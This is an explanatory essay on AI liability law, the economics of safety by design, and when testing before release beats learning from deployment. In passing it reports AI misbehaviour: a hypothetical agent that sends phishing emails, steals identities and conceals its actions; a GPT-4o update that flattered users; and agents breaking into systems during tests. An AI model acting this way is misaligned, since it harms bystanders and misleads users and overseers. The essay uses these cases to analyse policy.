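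But developers can't easily tell in advance what negligence law requires. A company is usually not liable for harm it could not have foreseen, and courts apply that rule flexibly. If a criminal uses a model to attack a bank, courts in different states might disagree about whether the developer is liable, as they do about whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings.

Courts are also slow to resolve such questions. A claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle before then, which leaves few precedents. Haykel notes that in August 2025 an American jury found a carmaker liable for the first time for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which had happened in 2019. AI companies may replace a model several times in six years, so a ruling on one design can come long after its engineers have moved on to others. The prospect of a long lawsuit can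 still make companies more careful, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, but companies can't learn from it which precautions are enough.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, adds that courts ask too narrow a question. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to ask AI companies whether they followed established safety practices, but not whether they should have built such a system at all. Courts would then overlook the basic design choices that early incentives are supposed to influence.

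Negligence law can also discourage companies from looking for problems. In the invented example, a developer that never measures the risk avoids creating a record that a claimant would need as evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, or count doing so in a company's favour. The Center's framework does both.

The objection is partly right, because negligence law already gives AI companies some reason to be careful and covers bystanders and accidents during testing. The case for a new statute is that it could specify what is expected of companies while they can still comply cheaply.

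### Liability when experts disagree

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. This is one of the main reasons for waiting, but Weil thinks it is a reason to rely on liability. Suppose one expert expects a product to cause two serious injuries a year and another expects fifty. A legislature that wants to set the right level of testing has to decide whom to believe, but one that relies on liability does not. At $3 million per case, the developer pays $6 million a year if the first expert is right and $150 million if the second is. The developer knows the product best and has a strong reason to find out which expert is right.

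Weil prefers strict, or no-fault, liability. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent, on its own, sends phishing emails, steals identities and hides what it is doing. The user was not careless, and the victims could lose a negligence case against the developer too, because they might be unable to name a precaution it should have taken. Rhode Island's SB 358, a bill that Weil helped design, would make the developer pay when an AI's conduct would be unlawful if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

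This works only if companies pay for most of the harm. In the invented example, the safeguard costs $7 million and is well worth it under strict liability, because it would cut the developer's yearly bill from $30 million to $18 million. If only half the victims were compensated, the saving would be $6 million, and the developer would do better without the safeguard. Many victims would probably get nothing. Someone whose bank password is stolen, for example, may never learn that an AI was involved. A company also cannot pay more than it has, so liability gives it little extra reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it several times over.

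Disagreement among experts creates another problem for liability. If five companies assess the same risk and one badly underestimates it, that company is the most likely to release the product. The threat of a lawsuit deters the companies that see the danger but has little effect on the one that underestimates it. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. They therefore want some precautions to be compulsory for every company that builds sufficiently powerful models, whatever it thinks of its own risks.

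Insurance could make companies consider the cost of future lawsuits when they design a product. Insurers charge premiums before anything goes wrong, and they can require testing, monitoring and documentation in return for cover, as participants in a RAND panel argued in Saunders-Medina's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A manager who doubts that a lawsuit will come still has to pay this year's premium. But insurers need to estimate how likely a loss is, and they may be unable to set a price for unprecedented catastrophes.

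Strict liability may also deter useful products. If a medical AI benefits many people who never pay for it, but its developer must pay for all its mistakes, the developer may release too few such products. Weil thinks such fears are overstated, because a technology as valuable as AI will attract investment anyway. Studies of how liability affects patents offer some evidence on this.

### What a safe harbour rewards

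Under the Center's framework, a developer that carries out the advance duties gets a limited safe harbour. It must test the system at least as stringently as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reduce the risks "to the extent possible" and disclose those that remain, and publish the Data Sheet. A court will then apply a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care, so a claimant can still win by proving otherwise.

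Critics worry that such arrangements reward paperwork. NIST's framework is a voluntary guide to managing risk, and a company can go through its steps without making the product much safer. The developer in the invented example could measure the risk, describe it accurately on the Data Sheet and still leave out the $7 million safeguard. At most, the few users who read the sheet and chose another product would be safer.

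The rules offer some protection against this. A developer that leaves out a worthwhile safeguard has not reduced the risk "to the extent possible", so it may not qualify for the presumption. If it does qualify, its own documents may help the claimant rebut the presumption, because they can show that it knew about the risk and had considered a safer design.

The presumption may also protect developers less than it appears to. Claimants under the framework already have to prove that the product was unreasonably unsafe, so having to prove a lack of reasonable care as well adds little to their burden. That makes the safe harbour less dangerous to victims but also less attractive to developers. Its value would depend on how much evidence courts required to set the presumption aside, which the framework does not specify.

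A stronger safe harbour would give developers complete immunity if they followed the rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this would remove developers' reason to do more than the rules require and could freeze safety practices while the field is still young.

American law on medical devices shows when immunity might be reasonable. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* summarises work by the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey on *Riegel v. Medtronic*. In that case, the Supreme Court blocked most product liability claims over high-risk devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's full review of safety and effectiveness. Makers of these devices get immunity because a regulator has already examined the evidence. Makers of devices that the agency cleared only because they resembled existing ones do not get the same protection. Under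 the Center's framework, no regulator has to approve a Data Sheet before release, so there is a good case for a rebuttable presumption but not for immunity.

Sharkey would allow a lawsuit over an approved device if it concerns a risk that the agency did not consider. A similar limit would improve an AI safe harbour. It would protect developers only for risks they had tested for, reduced and disclosed. Developers would then benefit from looking for problems, and an incomplete Data Sheet would give them less protection.

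### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, shares the Center's main idea. It relies almost entirely on liability, treating AI systems as products and letting people sue over them in federal court. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, stresses that the bill does not prescribe steps for developing AI but would still lead companies to treat safety as a priority.

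| | Center for Humane Technology's framework | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | The most capable models and listed high-risk uses | Almost any AI system |
| Test for a defective design | Risk-utility test at release | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks |
| Liability despite all possible care | No | Yes, if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous |
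| Testing and disclosure before release | Required, including an AI Data Sheet | Not required |
| Effect of following safety rules | Presumption of reasonable care | Evidence in the developer's favour, but no shield |
| Who can sue | Any person, including a company, and the US Attorney General | Individuals, groups of individuals, and state and US attorneys general |

The bill is tougher on developers in several ways. A product that breaks an applicable safety law counts as defective for the risks that law covers, and a product that complies can still be found defective. The bill would bar developers from using contracts to waive customers' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability. Harm includes financial and reputational injury, so a job applicant wrongly rejected by a defective program might have a claim under the bill but not under the EU directive. If the developer is insolvent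 or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay instead.

Claimants would still struggle to prove their cases. They would normally have to show a reasonable alternative design existed, which may require expensive experts and access to the developer's records. They could skip this step if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", but the bill does not define the phrase, as the law firm Leake & Andersson notes in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A court could also infer that a defect caused the harm if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect. That might help someone whose bank account an AI agent had emptied, but it would probably do less for a user with depression, which has many other causes.

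The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, if the lawsuit began afterwards. Another law firm, Barnes & Thornburg, thinks this raises concerns about fairness and due process, as it explains in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. Paying past victims may be just, but it has little to do with setting incentives at the outset, because it cannot change designs that companies have already finished.

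The AI LEAD Act has not become law. BillTrack50, a legislative database, lists its last action as referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King became cosponsors in March 2026, but PRIA's *AI LEAD Act* page lists no votes. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

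Other proposals have followed this year's incidents with AI agents. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care that would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Those talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A week later, Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

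After the midterms, Democrats began preparing bills for the new Congress that would require independent testing of advanced AI and address companies' liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). These plans are closer to the Center's framework than to the AI LEAD Act because they combine advance duties with liability.

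## The case that safety by design is a competitive advantage

Supporters of a third view think companies already have good commercial reasons to do safety work, whatever Congress does with these bills. They argue that safety by design, which treats safety as a requirement from the start, earns back more than it costs. If they are right, a company that skips the work is making a business mistake, and there is much less need for legal requirements.

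Daniela Amodei, the president and a co-founder of Anthropic, made this argument in a talk at Stanford's business school that McDowell (2026) published in June. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gets most of its revenue from businesses. Amodei said that these customers do not want a model that invents facts or gives harmful answers. Because businesses dislike risk, she said, "it's actually really good for business to be safe".

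Amodei also said that until recently she saw no conflict between safety and sales, but that models now improve so quickly that the two compete for time. Anthropic held back one model from general release because it could help people carry out cyberattacks. Customers wanted it anyway, and Amodei said making them wait was uncomfortable. She thinks some regulation will be necessary too.

Anthropic gains if people believe that safety pays, because customers then have a reason to choose Claude and investors worry less about the cost. But TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive and Daniela's brother, was concerned before he left OpenAI that market incentives could undermine safety. In February he said on a podcast that Anthropic faces great commercial pressure and that its staff "make it even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff" (Fortune (2026)).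 He added that Anthropic does more of this work than other companies, so the remark is also good publicity. The founders' statements are therefore weak evidence either way, and it is better to look at how safety might earn money.

### How safety might earn money

The simplest way safety by design gives a company an advantage is that buyers pay for reliability. Suppose a law firm uses a program to summarise contracts. If the program invents a clause in one summary out of fifty, a lawyer has to check them all, and the firm saves little time. If it does so in one out of five thousand, the firm can check a sample and will pay much more for the program. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, quotes Kate Jensen, an Anthropic executive who used to run its sales, as saying that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask.

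But a program that follows instructions reliably will also follow a fraudster's instructions, unless its developer has done other work that the law firm never notices. Reliability also overlaps with product quality. Kahn thinks Claude has won business customers largely because it performs better at tasks such as coding, so a sale to a bank doesn't show the bank was paying for safety.

How the developer earns its money also matters. Dario Amodei told Kahn that companies selling to consumers tend to make money from users' attention through advertising, which rewards addictive products. The companion chatbot from the previous section has a similar problem even without advertisements, because long conversations sell subscriptions. The law firm, by contrast, does not want to spend more time using its contract program.

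Some buyers can't purchase a product without assurance, meaning evidence such as test results or an independent audit. A hospital has to protect its patients' records and a bank has to satisfy its supervisors, so neither can choose a cheaper program unless they can show that it is secure. Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce told Kahn that customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed the company to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure. This demand comes partly from law, although the EU won't require a conformity assessment for new hiring software until December 2027.

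Safer products should also fail less often, which saves money on repairs, lawsuits and insurance. A developer that finds a flaw before release has to fix the product, but if it finds the same flaw a year later, it also has to warn customers, investigate what happened and perhaps defend itself in court. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge* lists legal liability, higher security costs and damaged trust among the ways an AI failure could hurt Anthropic. It also tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow the company's releases or limit what it earns from its most capable models.

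A company that sells itself as careful has more to lose from an accident. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October, before offering shares to the public, lists Dario Amodei's reputation as a risk to the business. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus also warns that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

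But preventing harm saves a company money only if it would have had to pay for that harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus has little on the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus on those risks. The omission is normal, since a prospectus exists to inform investors. But the omission also shows why savings from avoided failures give a company only a partial reason to protect bystanders.

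A developer that already tests its products and keeps good records can gain an advantage when new rules take effect, because it can go on selling while its rivals rush to comply. That advantage depends on the rules taking effect on time. A company that got its hiring software ready for the AI Act's original deadline of August 2026 has paid for work that its rivals can put off for another sixteen months.

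Companies that are ready for safety rules early also have a reason to lobby for them. In 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", by which he meant exaggerating the dangers of AI to win support for rules that Anthropic was best placed to meet. Even if he was right about the motive, the rules could still be good for the public. But because a company may gain from a rule, its support is poor evidence that the rule is good.

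Finally, one company's safety standard may push its rivals to match it. If one developer publishes how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, hospitals can ask other developers for the same figure, much as car buyers compare crash-test ratings. This would make chatbots safer across the market, but it would also erode the first company's advantage, because customers won't pay extra for something every chatbot has.

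### The Porter hypothesis

Economists have debated an older version of this claim since 1991, when Michael Porter of Harvard Business School suggested that strict environmental rules often help companies compete. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued that well-designed rules can lead companies to "innovation offsets", innovations that partly, or more than fully, pay for the cost of complying. Daniela Amodei argues that customers reward safety without being told to, while Porter argued that companies overlook profitable improvements until a rule makes them look.

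Porter and van der Linde argued that companies miss many profitable improvements because managers have limited attention and incomplete information. They were answering the objection that a company interested in profit would have made those improvements already. One of their examples is a voluntary US government programme that advised companies on lighting. Nearly 80 percent of the upgrades paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not made them before joining.

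Another example is the Robbins Company, a jewellery maker in Massachusetts that faced closure for breaking its water discharge permits. A treatment plant that met the existing limits would have cost about $500,000. Robbins instead spent $220,000 on a system that purified and reused its water. The system saved more than $115,000 a year, and the cleaner water improved the plating.

Porter and van der Linde compared pollution to manufacturing defects. Factories used to inspect their products for faults and repair the ones that customers sent back, until they learned it was cheaper to build quality into the design. Advocates of safety by design similarly argue that it is cheaper to build safety into an AI product than to fix problems later.

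Examples like Robbins show that offsets are possible, but not that they are common. Porter and van der Linde admitted that no list of cases could prove the general claim. The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied in the same issue of the journal. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they pointed out that the United States spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, while the estimated offsets were less than $2 billion.

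Later researchers separated the hypothesis into three versions, which *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) sets out. The weak version holds that regulation leads to innovation, whether or not the innovation is profitable. The strong version holds that the gains from this innovation often exceed the cost of complying. The narrow version holds that flexible rules encourage more innovation than rules that prescribe a method.

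The weak version has good support. *The impact of environmental regulation on clean innovation*, a study for the European Central Bank by Benatti, Groiss and colleagues, used data on more than three million firms in six countries from 2003 to 2019. When environmental policy became stricter, heavily polluting firms patented more clean technology. Their other patenting hardly changed, so the clean technology work did not seem to crowd it out.

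The strong version, the one that matters for whether safety pays, has much less support. Ambec and colleagues describe a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries, in which regulation encouraged innovation and the innovation improved business performance, but not by enough to offset the direct cost of the rules. In *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, Dechezlepretre and Sato (2017) reviewed the research and reached a similar conclusion, although they found that the harm to trade, jobs and productivity was small compared with general trends. In *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, Cohen and Tubb (2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications and found that the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely for countries and regions than for individual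 firms or industries.

Some of the disagreement may come from how long after a rule change researchers measure its effects. In 17 Quebec manufacturing sectors, stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year and raised it slightly in the second. The gains in the third and fourth years more than made up for the early loss. But Benatti and colleagues report mostly negative effects on the productivity of heavy polluters for five years after a policy became stricter.

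The evidence on the narrow version is mixed. Porter and van der Linde wanted regulators to let industry choose the method, to encourage continuous improvement and to keep uncertainty low. In the survey of 4,000 companies, standards that set a result led to more innovation than standards that prescribed a technology, which gives the narrow version some support. But in the European Central Bank study, subsidies and standards increased clean patenting, while market-based policies such as taxes and emissions trading, usually considered the most flexible, had no statistically significant effect.

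The reasoning behind the Porter hypothesis applies better to unreliable AI than to AI that harms third parties. A factory has paid for the chemicals it pours into a river, so cutting pollution can save it money. Similarly, when a chatbot invents facts, its developer has spent money on answers that drive customers away. But when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, its developer has not wasted anything it paid for.

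Porter and van der Linde also argue that the advantage of moving early depends on whether what companies learn is useful in other markets. Germany's early recycling rules gave German companies a lead in products with less packaging, which sold well. American companies gained little abroad from their expertise in cleaning up abandoned waste sites, because it was useful there only if other countries adopted similar rules. A European developer that becomes expert in the AI Act's assessments will have the same difficulty if no other large market requires them.

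### When the claim holds

Whether safety work pays for a particular company depends on a sum:

Extra profit = (customers × share who can see the safety × what each would pay for it) + (fall in the chance of a failure × third-party harm × share of that harm charged to the company) − cost of the work − profit lost to delay

A company can gain from safety by design in two ways. It can earn money from customers who value the safer product and can recognise it, and it can avoid court judgments, settlements or fines that it would otherwise expect to pay for harm to outsiders. For example, a hypothetical company has 100,000 customers, half of whom can judge how safe its product is and would pay $20 more for a safer version. Making the product safer lowers the chance of a $200 million accident by 3 percentage points. It costs $1 million and delays the release, which loses the company another $2 million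 in profit.

| | Company pays 10% of the harm | Company pays 50% of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Extra payments from customers | +$1.0 million | +$1.0 million |
| Expected harm it no longer pays for | +$0.6 million | +$3.0 million |
| Cost of the work | −$1.0 million | −$1.0 million |
| Profit lost to delay | −$2.0 million | −$2.0 million |
| Extra profit | −$1.4 million | +$1.0 million |

The safety work prevents $6 million of expected harm to outsiders. If the company pays for only a tenth of that harm, doing the work makes it $1.4 million poorer, so a profit-maximising manager will skip it. If the company pays for half, the same work earns it $1 million. The work becomes profitable once the company pays for more than a third of the harm. Whether safety by design pays therefore depends on the company's share of the bill, and a law can make it pay by charging companies for more of the harm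 they cause.

Sometimes market pressure is enough without the law. If the customers who can judge the product would pay $48 more instead of $20, the company breaks even while paying for only a tenth of the harm. A hospital might plausibly pay that much, because a failure would hurt it too and its staff can read a test report. A teenager choosing a chatbot is much less likely to, and market pressure can't work when the customer is buying the harm itself, as with a nudification app.

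If disclosure rules required a published data sheet that let every customer judge the product, the extra payments would double to $2 million. The company would still lose $0.4 million if it paid for a tenth of the harm, but it would break even at a sixth instead of a third. Disclosure could therefore let a legislature achieve the same result with less liability. This assumes that customers read the sheet and care about what is in it.

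If an advance duty makes every rival do the same testing, customers can't leave for a company that skipped it, so each company loses less from the delay. Porter and van der Linde said one purpose of regulation is to stop a company from gaining ground by avoiding the investment. But customers also stop paying extra, since every product now has the same safeguard. If the extra payments and the loss from delay both fall to zero, each company saves $0.6 million in expected harm and spends $1 million on the work. It is $0.4 million worse off than with no duty, and the work gives it neither an advantage nor a disadvantage against its rivals.

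Even a company that advertises its safety may want its rivals to slow down too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will slow its most advanced development only as part of an industry-wide effort (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

Raising the share of the harm that a company must pay for has less effect on a small company. At 50 percent, the company in the example would owe $100 million after an accident. A start-up worth $30 million would go bankrupt before paying that much, so it would pay for only 15 percent of the harm. Whatever share the statute set, the start-up would lose at least $1.1 million by doing the safety work.

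The sum leaves out the company's own repair bills and the contracts with banks and hospitals that it could not have won without assurance. Including either would raise the calculated profit from safety work. The sum also leaves out the damage that one company's accident does to the reputation of the others, which gives the whole industry a reason to care about the safety of its least careful member.

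The table's most important omission is what users lose from the delay. It includes the company's $2 million in lost profit, but people usually get more out of a product than they pay for it. If each of the 100,000 customers loses $100 worth of use, together they lose $10 million. That is more than the $6 million of harm avoided plus the $2 million that the greater safety is worth to the customers themselves. A company that paid for half the harm would still choose the delay, because it would earn $1 million from it. Charging companies for harm can therefore make safety work profitable even when users lose more from the delay than everyone gains in safety. The loss would be smaller if customers could use a rival's product while they waited.

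The company also has to estimate the 3-point fall in the chance of an accident before it does the work. If the real fall were 1 point, the company would lose $1 million even if it paid for half the harm. Its estimate depends on how much testers can learn about a product that nobody outside the company has used yet.

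## Whether waiting or deploying teaches more about harm

A company can look for a product's harms before release or learn about them afterward. Lab learning uses time and testing, without wide use, while learning by deployment depends on people using the product. It also matters whether adoption is reversible, meaning that people can scale back their use once someone discovers a harm.

Two economic models describe a planner who weighs a technology's benefits and harms to everyone and chooses how widely society uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about harms in the lab, and conclude that it should adopt a dangerous technology gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that society learns about harms by deploying the technology, and often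 reaches the opposite conclusion.

### Waiting for a disaster that may never come

Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy of many sectors, such as banks, hospitals and schools. Each uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, such as a wave of disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. They give the example of schools, which may be unable to remove language models once students rely on them, even if the models turn out to harm learning.

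Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. The planner learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

The table gives the model's symbols and an invented set of values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | How well the new technology suits a sector | 1 |
| q | Quality gap (the logarithm of new quality divided by old) | 0.2, so the new technology is about 22% better |
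| μ | Current probability that a disaster will ever come | 30% or 10% |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is one | 0.05 |
| η | Chance that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back | 0.5 |
| ρ | Yearly rate at which the planner discounts the future | 4% |
| gO, gN | Yearly growth in the quality of the old and new technologies | 1% and 3% |

Damage also differs between sectors. A damage of 1 cancels everything the sector produces with the new technology, and a damage of 3 costs three times as much. Suppose that damages are spread evenly from 1 to 3. A sector should adopt if its damage is below a threshold L, given by

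(L − α)/(ρ − gN) = (α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − gO)

The formula compares this year's gain from switching with the expected loss from getting stuck. When μ is 10 percent, a sector with a damage of 1.5 produces 0.82 units with the old technology for every unit it would produce with the new one, so switching gains it 0.18 units this year. The yearly chance that a disaster arrives and traps the sector is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.25 percent.

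A trapped sector loses everything it would have produced with the old technology, which is worth 0.82/0.03, or about 27. Its damage also exceeds its output by 0.5 a year. This net loss grows at 3 percent a year while the planner discounts it at 4 percent, so its total value is 0.5/0.01, or 50. The expected loss is 0.25 percent of 77, or 0.19. That is slightly more than the gain of 0.18, so the sector should wait.

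| Probability of a disaster (μ) | Growth of the new technology (gN) | Threshold (L) | Share of sectors that should adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 0.97 | None |
| 10% | 3% | 1.45 | About 23% |
| 10% | 2% | 1.90 | About 45% |

With slightly different values, including damages of up to five times output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology improves faster. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users in two months. But the 40- and 60-year figures depend on guesses, such as the 20 percent chance of disaster that Acemoglu and Lensman start from. That is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also include lesser disasters.

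### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

The last row of the table shows that more sectors should adopt the new technology when it improves more slowly. This seems backwards, but a trapped sector's losses grow along with the technology. At 3 percent growth, the sector with a damage of 1.5 faces a future net loss worth 50. At 2 percent, that loss is worth 25, the expected loss falls to 0.13, and adopting becomes worthwhile.

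Acemoglu and Lensman also argue that if a technology improves quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of them.

The table compares the two growth rates at the same quality gap, but a faster technology also widens that gap more over time. Suppose both versions start with a 30 percent chance of disaster and a gap of 0.2, and no disaster occurs. The faster technology should be slightly ahead for about the first three years. After ten years, 21 percent of sectors should have adopted the faster technology and 26 percent the slower one. After twenty years, the shares should be 57 and 74 percent.

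The result also requires damages larger than the technology's output. If a disaster destroyed only half of a sector's output, the other half would remain. Faster growth makes that half more valuable, so getting stuck matters less and adoption should speed up. Damage must also grow as the technology becomes more capable. When Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) holds damages fixed instead, faster progress favours faster adoption.

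Some people think many of the feared harms from AI grow with capability. This seems right for misuse, since a model that writes better code can also break into more computers. It is less convincing for mistakes, because a program that ranks job applicants would probably overlook fewer good candidates as it improved, and that progress would be a reason to adopt it sooner.

Without intervention, companies in this model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose a disaster would cause damage of 2 in a sector, but its companies would pay for only 1.2. With a 10 percent chance of disaster and 3 percent growth, waiting is better if the damage exceeds 1.45. The companies adopt because their share is below that threshold, even though the total damage is above it. A tax equal to the expected damage they ignore, here 20 percent of the sector's output, would make them wait.

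A government may not know enough to set a separate tax for every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler policy in which low-damage sectors adopt freely and high-damage sectors wait until the technology has a safer record. They call it a regulatory sandbox, although the EU uses that term for supervised testing.

### When only use reveals the harm

Gans objects to the assumption that society learns about a technology's harms at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. His model has two periods. Adoption brings a benefit b in each period, and if the technology is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner puts the chance that the technology is harmful at μ and values the second period at δ times the first. The chance of discovering a real harm in the first period equals the share of society using the technology, so it rises from zero with no adoption to certainty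 with full adoption.

Suppose b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. In a single period, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm, μ, is below 25 percent. But if adoption is reversible, a planner who puts that chance at 35 percent should still adopt fully. The expected loss in the first period is 0.4. The technology then has a 65 percent chance of proving harmless and bringing a benefit of 1 in the second period, and that chance is worth 0.585 today. If the technology proves harmful, the planner withdraws it and loses nothing more. The expected gain over both periods is therefore 0.185.

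In general, full adoption is worthwhile if

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

Collecting the terms in μ gives

μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

which is about 39 percent in the example. The January 2024 draft prints d − δb in the denominator, but the payoff in its own proof gives d + δb. The misprint would raise the limit to 61 percent.

If adoption is irreversible, discovering a harm helps much less because the first users are stuck with it. Wide adoption makes discovery more likely but also traps more people. When some adoption is worthwhile but full adoption is not, the planner should choose the share

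x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b))

At μ = 20 percent, this gives about 69 percent. The draft's printed formula would give 94 percent, which again does not match the draft's payoffs. At μ = 35 percent, the planner should not adopt at all.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Adoption now if reversible | Adoption now if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | About 69% |
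| 27% | Full | About 45% |
| 35% | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None |

The most surprising result is in the 27 percent row, where the planner should let almost half of society adopt, even though the planner expects adoption to lose money in the first period and cannot reverse it. Adoption is worthwhile here only because of what it might reveal. Without any learning, the planner should let no one adopt.

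### How good a test has to be

Gans also considers a laboratory test that has a fixed chance of finding a real harm before anyone uses the technology. With the same figures, we can calculate how high that chance must be to justify waiting.

In the earlier example of a reversible technology with a 35 percent chance of harm, immediate release is worth 0.185. The planner could instead wait one period for the test and then release the technology if the test finds nothing. Waiting is better if the test would catch harm at least 58 percent of the time. If the chance of harm is only 20 percent, even a perfect test does not justify the wait, because the planner gives up a period of benefits to avoid damage that would soon become apparent anyway.

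Irreversibility changes that second answer. At 20 percent, waiting is better than the 69 percent release if the test catches a real harm at least 47 percent of the time. These comparisons leave out testing the product while some people already use it.

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people learn about the harms during it. This is a fair criticism of an open-ended pause, but a weaker one of a six-month test for a particular danger.

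### Chatbots, agents and open-weight models

Neither assumption fits all of AI. Gans expects learning in the lab to work when a product behaves there as it will in the world, as drugs and building materials mostly do. He expects it to work badly when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change how millions of people behave.

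A company can find a danger before general release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, which it held back because of the model's hacking ability. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. Testers can measure hacking ability in a laboratory by giving the model software to attack and counting how often it succeeds.

A chatbot's effect on its users is harder to measure in advance. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the change caused it to flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later said its tests and a small trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery.

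The episode supports Gans in that people discovered the problem through use and OpenAI could reverse the release. But a laboratory test could also have found the harm if someone had written one. Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it could check later versions before releasing them. Deployment can therefore improve laboratory testing if someone turns each discovery into a test.

A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers more easily than it can undo the chatbot's effects. If a user became ill while a new version was in use, restoring the old version would not make them well. In Gans's model, reversing adoption prevents further damage but does not repair damage already done.

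AI agents fall in between. Testers can give an agent a fake bank account or a copy of a company's network and see what it does, but they cannot anticipate every system it will encounter. The test environment may not be isolated either, as this year's break-ins by agents during tests showed. The provider can shut an agent down but may not be able to recover money or data the agent has already sent elsewhere.

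Open-weight models are the clearest case of irreversible adoption. The developer can stop distributing a model but cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. It also learns less from their use, because it does not see the conversations. A developer could keep the benefits of openness by first offering a model through its own servers and publishing the weights later. The first stage would be reversible, and outsiders could look for problems before the weights were published.

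That order would not suit every danger. If a harm appears only when people modify the weights, it won't show up in a hosted version, and the developer would have to make such modifications itself before publishing the weights. The case for testing before release is therefore much stronger for open-weight models with potentially large harms than for a chatbot update that the company can quickly withdraw.

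### Releasing to a few people first

There are options between keeping a technology in the laboratory and releasing it everywhere. Acemoglu and Lensman admit that early adoption might help society learn, which could justify trying a technology in a few sectors. Discussing their model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economics blog Marginal Revolution makes the same point and adds that rival countries with worse values also strengthen the case for speed. Gans also called for more small-scale experiments in a magazine article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024).

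Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build this option into a model. A regulator decides whether a developer may release its product to everyone or must try it on a limited group first. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve a wider release or withdraw the product. They cite the restricted release of Claude Mythos as a real example, although Anthropic chose that restriction itself.

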